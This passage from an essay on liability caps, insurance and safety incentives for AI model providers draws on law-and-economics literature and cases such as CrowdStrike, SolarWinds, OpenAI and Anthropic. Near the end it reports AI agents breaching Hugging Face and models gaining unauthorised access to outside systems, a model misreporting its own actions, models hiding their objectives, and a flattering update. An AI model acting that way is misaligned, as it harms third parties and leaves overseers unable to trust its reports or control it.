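That is nearly five times the saving under an unbreakable cap. If the chance of losing the cap were about 24%, the rollout would pay for itself even if the provider's sales were not at risk. A few rulings that lifted caps because basic tests were missing could therefore change how companies release software, even if most customers still recovered little. The effect would be much weaker for an unusual evaluation that no court would call a basic precaution.

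Polinsky and Shavell (2009), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that liability adds much for widely sold products. They report that researchers have not found significant safety improvements from product liability, perhaps because companies already fear lost sales and must obey safety regulations. In the published article (2010), they accept that liability may be worth having where those pressures are weak.

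Both situations occur with foundation models. Everyone notices an outage, so a provider with frequent outages will lose customers. But deployers struggled to trace the bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025, and customers can't punish a provider for a failure they blame on something else. That provider may also avoid paying damages. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages in the cases that succeed. If a provider pays for only one failure in four, a court would have to quadruple the damages to give it the right incentive. A liability cap weakens that incentive by limiting what the provider pays.

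Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell put the average legal expense at more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches the victim of a product accident. Shavell's earlier *Liability for Accidents* (2005) shows that lawsuits are worth this expense as a deterrent only if the expected legal costs are lower than the harm the lawsuits prevent minus the cost of the extra care. For the staged rollout, that net gain is $10 million. If the provider were liable for the whole $2 billion and legal costs were a dollar per dollar of damages, the expected legal costs after the rollout would be $20 million, and the lawsuits would fail the test. They would pass if legal costs were below 50 cents per dollar of damages, which is plausible for very large business disputes.

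### Could deployers bargain for safer releases?

Businesses can set their own prices and terms, so they might reach the right level of care without help from the courts. If customers know exactly how risky a product is, they pay less for a riskier one, and Shavell notes that the seller then takes the right amount of care even without liability.

In the example, each deployer bears $1.9 million of the loss after the provider has paid up to its cap. The rollout is therefore worth $19,000 to each deployer, and it costs the provider $10,000 per deployer. If the provider ran the rollout and charged each deployer another $15,000, both would be better off.

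The first obstacle is that deployers can't observe how well a provider tests its models. A competitor could promise the same rollout, skip it and charge less. Customers who can't tell the two apart won't pay the extra $15,000. A careful provider could distinguish itself by offering a higher liability cap, which would cost it less than it would cost a careless one. With a cap of $1 million per deployer, the expected payout is $10 million for a provider that runs the rollout and $20 million for one that doesn't. The leading providers don't offer this in their standard terms.

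Even a well-informed deployer would struggle to justify paying for the rollout alone, because it would spend $10 million for a benefit of $19,000 and would get the same benefit free if other deployers paid. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem with one provider and several competing deployers, each of which negotiates its fee separately. In the main version, the deployers bear all the costs of accidents. The provider still invests in safety because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it collects only part of the value it creates.

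The shortfall can be large. Suppose deployers pay a fixed subscription, the provider has half the bargaining power, and deployers do some safety training of their own. If a hundredfold increase in the provider's safety data is worth only a tenfold increase in a deployer's own data, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. The deployers would be willing to pay for more as a group, but they can't because each negotiates separately with the provider.

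In Tsoy's theoretical model, a provider with more bargaining power invests more in safety because it keeps more of the resulting value. Deployers with weak bargaining power may therefore still get safer foundation models, even though small ones can't negotiate a higher liability cap. This result depends on deployers knowing how safe the foundation model is. If they don't, a powerful provider can charge a high fee without investing in safety. Tsoy's analysis also covers only routine errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes.

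The last obstacle is that deployers bargain only for themselves. In the example, each owes its shops $0.8 million. If a deployer's contracts barred the shops' claims, the rollout would be worth only $11,000 to that deployer. If insurance also paid some of the deployers' own losses, as in the worked example, the rollout would save the deployers a total of $9 million and the provider $1 million. Those savings would only equal the rollout's cost, so they would gain nothing from a deal, even though the rollout would avert $20 million of expected loss. A patient who uses a medication app takes no part in the negotiations either. Liability is most clearly useful here, because it makes the provider take account of people who never agreed to the risk.

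### Why deployers should bear some of the loss

Deployers control part of the risk. In the example, each could block any price that differs from the previous day's by more than half. Suppose this check costs $2,000 and would reduce a deployer's loss in a failure from $2 million to $0.5 million. Even if the chance of a failure is 1%, the check reduces the expected loss by $15,000. But if the provider had to repay every loss in full, the deployer would gain nothing from the check and might not add it.

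That is a good reason not to compensate deployers unconditionally, but it only weakly supports a cap that leaves them with 95% of the loss. The law can instead make the provider pay in full only when the deployer took reasonable care. Shavell shows that under such a rule both sides take the right amount of care, if courts set the right standard. Deployers run the check to protect their claims, and the provider tests its updates because it expects to pay. Courts already reduce damages for customers who contributed to their own losses, as CrowdStrike wants them to do with Delta.

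Courts can judge only the care they can observe, though, and they rarely ask how much a company should use a product. A deployer with reasonable checks might let the model price 10,000 products instead of 100, and if it expected full compensation, it would ignore the added risk. Shavell proves that no ordinary liability rule gives both sides the right incentives for care and level of use, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The provider could in theory pay $2 billion to the state while the deployers bore their own losses, but the deployers would then have little financial reason to help prove what went wrong.

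Regulators also have to decide whether to put pressure on providers, deployers or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a company that adapts it. Weak safety rules that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe, probably because the developer leaves more of the safety work to its customer. Suitable standards for both companies produce better results than no regulation. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect in a model that includes competition between deployers, so the effect may depend on how the market works.

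### Companies too poor to pay

Liability cannot cost a company more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Such a person also has little reason to buy full insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium would go toward covering the $70,000 they could not have paid anyway.

The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a small provider with $600 million in assets, no liability cap and no reputation to protect might cut its chance of losing everything from 2% to 1% by staging the rollout. The expected saving is $6 million, so it won't spend $10 million on the rollout. Under a negligence rule, a provider that stages the rollout owes nothing even if the release fails. Staging then removes the whole 2% risk of losing everything,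 an expected saving of $12 million, so the provider goes ahead. This advantage disappears if courts hold a careless provider liable only for failures that the staged rollout would have prevented. Those are half of all failures, so the expected saving falls back to $6 million.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay a $20 billion judgment, but that OpenAI and Anthropic might not be able to. The conclusion is out of date for Anthropic, whose liquidity was several times $20 billion by September 2026. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, which could benefit from more demand for insurance, but states that AIUC did not fund the research.

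The problem is now more serious for smaller providers and for deployers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to start-ups that sell AI legal help, many of which have little money and limit their liability by contract. A start-up with $1 million has little to lose if its model gives thousands of clients bad advice, so it has little reason to pay its provider for a safer model.

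A government could require companies to hold a minimum amount of money before they sell a risky product. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this would also exclude some small companies whose products do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance lets more of them stay in the market, but its effect on how careful companies are depends on what the insurer can observe.

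Suppose the law made the provider with $600 million buy $2 billion of insurance. If the insurer could verify the rollout, running it would lower a fair premium from $40 million to $20 million, so the provider would run it. If the insurer couldn't verify it, the premium would be the same with or without the rollout, and a failure would cost the provider nothing. Compulsory insurance would then remove even the $6 million incentive the provider had before.

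Some disasters are too large for any company or insurer to cover. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes larger punitive damages for such risks, including after "near misses". A provider would pay extra for a small failure if it had risked a much larger one. The paper also recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Insurers would gain from that requirement, and three of the paper's seven authors work for companies in the Aioi insurance group.

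### When insurers improve safety and when they weaken it

Like a government guarantee, insurance can create moral hazard. But insurers can also inspect their customers, charge careful ones less, refuse to cover reckless ones and pay for safety research. In Trout's model, insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. That requires a customer who was taking too little care to begin with, and an insurer with the means and motive to make them take more.

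Trout expects insurers to improve safety more when a catastrophe harms outsiders than when it harms the company's own customers, because customers already avoid unsafe products. One example of harm to customers is an AI coding agent whose bug shuts down a major technology platform, which resembles many upstream failures. But Trout also reports that companies take less care when customers can't see how safe a product is. Deployers see very little of a provider's testing, so an insurer could help by inspecting the provider and risking its own money on the result.

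An insurer may also care about benefits that its customers ignore. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. That protection matters little to the homeowner but a lot to an insurer that covers the whole street. In the worked example, the deployers' insurers pay $550 million after the faulty update, so the staged rollout would save them $5.5 million. A single insurer covering all the deployers would have far more reason to press for the staged rollout than a deployer with $19,000 at stake. If 50 insurers shared the business, each could again wait for the others to act.

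An insurer's influence also depends on the precaution. Shavell observes that insurers can check whether a safety device is installed more easily than they can check how people behave. An insurer could probably confirm that a provider releases updates in stages and can reverse them quickly. Judging whether a safety evaluation was thorough would be much harder, especially as each new model may need different tests. An insurer that can't judge care at all can still charge more as the provider's sales grow, which discourages risky expansion but doesn't discourage the provider from skipping a test.

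Insurers can respond to liability by reducing harm or just by reducing their own payouts. Trout credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve US workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after new laws had made employers clearly liable. Better technology also contributed, so the size of the insurers' contribution is uncertain. In cyber insurance, by contrast, some insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This can reduce the insurer's payout while leaving the company no better protected against the next attack.

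Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout quotes, think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce risks. Current policy limits support their view. An insurer that has promised a provider at most $50 million saves only $500,000 in expected claims from the staged rollout, so it cannot offer a discount close to the rollout's $10 million cost. Trout agrees that insurers won't take on catastrophic AI risks without government intervention and, like Dattani, prefers a mutual insurer.

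### Whether strict liability costs victims more than it saves them

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Mark Geistfeld objects that scholars who favour strict liability for AI companies overlook the cost of insurance. According to the abstract, which Robinette reproduces, a company's liability insurer often pays for injuries that the victim's own health insurance already covers. Customers pay for both policies because companies add the cost of liability insurance to their prices.

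Suppose strict liability adds $5 a year to the price of a medication app. Of that, $2 is offset because the app becomes safer and the average user's expected harm falls by that amount. Another $2 pays for losses that users' own insurance would not have covered. The remaining dollar goes on duplicate cover and legal costs, so the average user is a dollar worse off despite the safer app. If strict liability prevented $4 of harm instead, users would be better off. Subrogation can also reduce the duplication, if health insurers use the money they recover to lower their premiums.

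The objection is weaker for the financial losses that most upstream failures cause. Most Americans have health insurance, but in the worked example only 400 of the 1,000 deployers were insured against losing their own income, and even they bore more than half of that loss. Making the provider liable for more of the lost income would duplicate relatively little insurance.

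## What providers changed after costly failures

After a costly failure, a supplier faces lawsuits, angry customers and regulators at once, so it is hard to tell which of them made it change. Timing gives some evidence. If the supplier adopts a precaution before anyone sues, no court forced it to, although it may have expected a lawsuit. The size of each potential loss also helps, because in the care model a supplier responds most to whatever could cost it most.

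### CrowdStrike's staged updates

Before the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike let customers run Falcon one or two versions behind the latest release, but it sent configuration files to everyone at once, with no option to delay them. On 24 July, five days after the outage, it promised to release these files in stages, starting with a small test group, and to let customers decide when and where to install them.

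CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis of 6 August listed six findings. One was that Falcon did not check whether it was reading beyond its available data fields. Earlier tests had missed the problem because they never made the program read the 21st field. The last finding was that CrowdStrike should have released the files in stages. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

| Date in 2024 | CrowdStrike's response | Legal or political event |
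|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Promises staged updates, more testing and customer control | |
| 25 July | Adds the missing check to Falcon | |
| 30 July | | Shareholders sue |
| 5 August | | Airline passengers sue |
| 6 August | Publishes the root-cause analysis | |
| 24 September | Describes its changes to Congress | A House subcommittee questions an executive |
| 25 October | | Delta sues |

CrowdStrike made its main promises before the first widely reported lawsuit. Its lawyers must have expected lawsuits by then, but that was a poor reason to delay repairs, because US courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later precaution as proof that a company was careless before.

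The outage was expensive for CrowdStrike even without a court judgment. It offered customers "commitment packages" of extra products or subscription time, and in August 2024 it told investors these would reduce revenue by about $60 million over the next two quarters. It also reported about $95 million in outage-related costs, including legal fees, over the three quarters to April 2025.

If Delta's contract cap holds, the airline will recover less than $10 million, a sixth of the estimated cost of the packages. But suppose Delta has a one-in-ten chance of recovering its full $500 million and otherwise gets $10 million. The expected cost of that one lawsuit is then

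0.1 × $500 million + 0.9 × $10 million = $59 million

On those assumptions, Delta's lawsuit gave CrowdStrike about as much reason to be careful as the concessions to all its customers did.

Investors' reaction involved far more money. CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value, roughly $30 billion, within about two weeks, then recovered by early 2025. The fall probably reflected fears of both lawsuits and lost customers, so it doesn't show how much each fear contributed.

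Few customers left. CrowdStrike reported that it kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, roughly half a percentage point less than before the outage. The new controls and free products may have persuaded some to stay. Others had years left on their contracts or would have found it expensive to replace security software on thousands of computers. Deployers can usually switch models faster than that, so model providers may have more reason to fear losing customers.

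CrowdStrike's competitors changed too, partly because of Microsoft. By 2025 Microsoft required security companies in its Windows partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It had a strong interest in doing so because the public had seen Windows computers crash. A company that controls access to a platform can impose a precaution on a whole industry without waiting for a court to define reasonable care. A cloud company that resells models could likewise impose precautions on the companies that provide them.

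Judge Robert Pitman dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). The shareholders argued that executives had created a culture that put speed ahead of safety to maximise profits. Securities fraud requires misleading investors deliberately or with severe recklessness, and Pitman found that the shareholders had not alleged enough to support this. He did not decide whether the company had rushed its updates. The ruling means that securities law gave the executives little reason to slow down, provided they were not knowingly or recklessly misleading investors about their testing.

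### SolarWinds and its build system

SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, discovered in December 2020 that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion product. As many as 18,000 customers installed the updates. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The attackers had inserted the code during the build, the step that turns programmers' source code into the program customers install, so a review of the source code would not have found it.

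In January 2021 SolarWinds' new chief executive announced a security programme called "Secure by Design". The company later began building each release in several separate environments and comparing the results, so an attacker now has to corrupt every environment in the same way to avoid detection.

Liability came later and cost the company little. SolarWinds agreed in late 2022 to pay shareholders $26 million, which its insurers funded. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company in October 2023. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, leaving a claim that a security statement on the company's website exaggerated its precautions, and the commission dropped that claim in November 2025. Claims like this encourage companies to describe their security accurately or to publish less about it.

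Sales to the government were probably a stronger motive. In May 2021 President Biden signed an order that led agencies to demand evidence of secure development from their software suppliers. SolarWinds had many federal customers and risked losing them if it could not show that its updates were safe.

### Would more liability raise prices?

Pitman dismissed the stranded passengers' suit and argued that liability would give security companies "a strong incentive to charge more for their services to offset that risk" (Kay, 2025, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*).

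He is probably right that prices would rise, but that alone doesn't make liability a bad idea. Suppose a supplier charges an airline $4 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of an outage that costs passengers $200 million. Full liability would add $2 million a year to the supplier's expected costs. If the supplier passed it all on, its price would rise by half. An airline that sells 50 million tickets a year could recover the increase by charging four cents more per ticket, and passengers would get compensation after an outage.

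The supplier could also spend $500,000 on staged updates that halve the risk. Its expected damages would fall to $1 million, so the total increase would be $1.5 million instead of $2 million. A supplier that competes on price would have good reason to do this. Pitman's ruling rested on the Airline Deregulation Act, so he did not need to decide whether such changes would be worth their cost.

The example leaves out legal expenses, which could use up much of the benefit when thousands of passengers each lose a few hundred dollars. It also assumes that the supplier keeps selling to airlines.

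### When suppliers leave

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers. Vitek, a small American company, made jaw implants from a material that contained DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, although each implant contained only about five cents' worth of Teflon. DuPont won almost every case but spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself. Other materials companies faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants at about the same time. DuPont and several others largely stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

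Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies, before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, which a general slowdown in medical research would not explain, because it should have reduced both. The suppliers' own patents on polymers, the family of materials that includes Teflon, did not change significantly. The lawsuits therefore held back the companies that used the materials, but there was no clear sign that suppliers put more effort into inventing better ones. Patents measure invention rather than safety, though, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous.

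The parallel with foundation models is closest when the model is sound but the product using it is risky and earns the provider little. Suppose a medication app pays a provider $20,000 a year, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that the provider must pay $5 million over an injury. The expected cost is $25,000 a year, so the provider would do better to ban such apps. It would be much less likely to stop selling models to businesses altogether, because those sales bring in billions.

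The parallel is weaker for a faulty update. DuPont could do little to make Vitek's implants safer, but a model provider can test and withdraw its update. The US Congress drew a similar distinction in a 1998 law that lets suppliers of implant materials leave most of these lawsuits early, unless their material fails to meet the agreed specifications. A similar law for AI would need a specification to judge the model against, but the leading providers promise almost nothing about the quality of their models' answers.

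Buyers' fear can improve safety in markets where lawsuits might drive suppliers away. Galasso and Luo (2021) studied CT scanners in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, after news reports in late 2009 that hospitals had exposed patients to too much radiation. Manufacturers responded by patenting more ways to reduce radiation and bringing more new products to market. The researchers attribute this mainly to customers becoming more aware of the danger. Hospitals could compare the doses from different scanners, but a deployer can't easily compare how often two models will make a rare mistake.

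### Whether cyber insurance improves security

There is some evidence that insurers make companies safer, but it is not strong. *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place* (Mott, Turner, Nurse and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with nearly 100 people who worked in or around British cyber insurance. After heavy losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, insurers raised prices and began to refuse customers that lacked basic protections. Participants thought this had improved security among businesses that wanted cover.

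The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much those businesses would have improved anyway. Many feared ransomware regardless of their insurers' demands. Insurers also have less influence when competition is strong, because customers who dislike one insurer's requirements can buy from another.

It is also unclear whether insurers demand the right precautions. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023) compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by applying standard secure settings, were nearly six times less likely to have had an incident. The difference was much smaller for multi-factor authentication, the second login step that insurers commonly require. Careful companies tend to take many precautions at once, so neither difference is the effect of a single measure.

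Cyber insurers can learn which controls matter from thousands of claims, but an insurer of model providers would have few comparable claims.

### OpenAI's release decisions

On 2 May 2025, days after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in April, OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if numerical test results were good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let some users try updates early, and announce even subtle changes. Announcing changes could help deployers most, because they can't test their products before an update they don't know is coming.

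Adam Raine's parents sued almost four months later. OpenAI's standard contract gave deployers almost no claim over a change in how a model behaves toward users, so contractual liability is an unlikely cause, and public embarrassment is a more likely one. Outsiders have little way to check how consistently OpenAI has kept its promises.

After its agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and expanded its monitoring to cover all internal use of models with access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said the pause hurt it competitively and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind.

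In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, OpenAI gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: the breach, and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra did reach that level, so the policy required stronger safeguards. A company can rewrite its own policy, but ignoring a published one after a well-known accident would damage its reputation and give future plaintiffs useful evidence.

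On 28 September OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks before its planned launch. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the limits of its task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

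Here a provider found a fault before release and gave up or postponed the income from the model, which is close to the behaviour that people in the liability debate hope to encourage. Its contracts gave it little reason to do this, because they would have left deployers with most of the cost of a bad release.

Uncapped liability may have mattered more, because an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers harms someone who never accepted OpenAI's terms, as had just happened to Hugging Face. But political pressure was also intense. Beaumont notes that OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies faced new demands for accountability. OpenAI's stated reason was that the model had not met its standard.

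In another case the government was clearly the cause. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request concerned security, so the stages would not necessarily have helped deployers find ordinary faults. It shows how quickly a government can get a staged release, whereas Delta and CrowdStrike were still in court over an untested update well over a year after the outage.

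### What a delay costs Anthropic

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations show that a model needs more testing. Such decisions could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, also quotes the company's warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

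A provider can therefore lose customers by delaying a release as well as by failing. If a delay sent 0.1% of Anthropic's business with its larger customers to competitors, the company would lose about $26 million in annual revenue, more than the $10 million cost of the staged rollout in the earlier example. Society would lose much less, so a provider that fears losing business to rivals may release a model too early even if it expects to pay for much of the damage.

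On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards.

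Amodei said the training delay was not a response to a particular incident. However, according to Mills, Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The delay was partly meant to protect the model from theft, which does not prevent a faulty update. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) attributes what appears to be the same delay to safeguards against theft.

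Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not visibly punish the company. But many things can move a share price in a single day, and Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributes much of the pressure for safer practices to recruitment. He writes that when candidates tell a rival they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, the rival soon becomes more interested in it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own strategy, and he gives no figures. The effect is plausible for a practice that outsiders can see, such as inviting independent evaluators, but less so for the number of unit conversions a company tests before an update.

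Anthropic's legal structure also makes it easier to delay releases. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic also planned to give a company owned by its founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. This would make it hard for other investors to force a faster release, but would leave the founders free to choose one.

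Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was more sceptical of the October filing, arguing that it played down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety and that the company would not slow down on its own. The delay a month later suggests that it would, though six weeks is only modest evidence.

Future decisions of this kind will depend on whether tests still work. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models have become better at hiding their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Stronger liability would not help a provider find a fault that its best tests can't detect, but it might encourage the provider to invest in better tests or release fewer models.

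### Changes that followed lawsuits

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, argued in September 2026 that developers should "stop pretending" they need a regulatory approval process that displaces product liability. Talking Points Memo quoted the remark in *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* and agreed that liability is a key issue, though it distrusts Sacks. The clearest support for his view comes from lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly harmed teenagers, in which plaintiffs sought damages for deaths, not lost profits.

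Character.AI announced new protections for minors in October 2024, as Megan Garcia's lawsuit became public. In October 2025, five months after a judge let most of her case proceed, the company said it would end open-ended chats, a central feature of the product, for users under 18. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after Raine's parents sued in August 2025 and launched them by the end of September.

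Even here, liability was only one of the pressures. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in October. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban. But the lawsuits had helped draw this attention. Garcia's complaint put her son's conversations on the public record, where reporters and legislators could read them. A deployer that loses money through a faulty update usually has to take its complaint to private arbitration, so its case is unlikely to attract the same attention.
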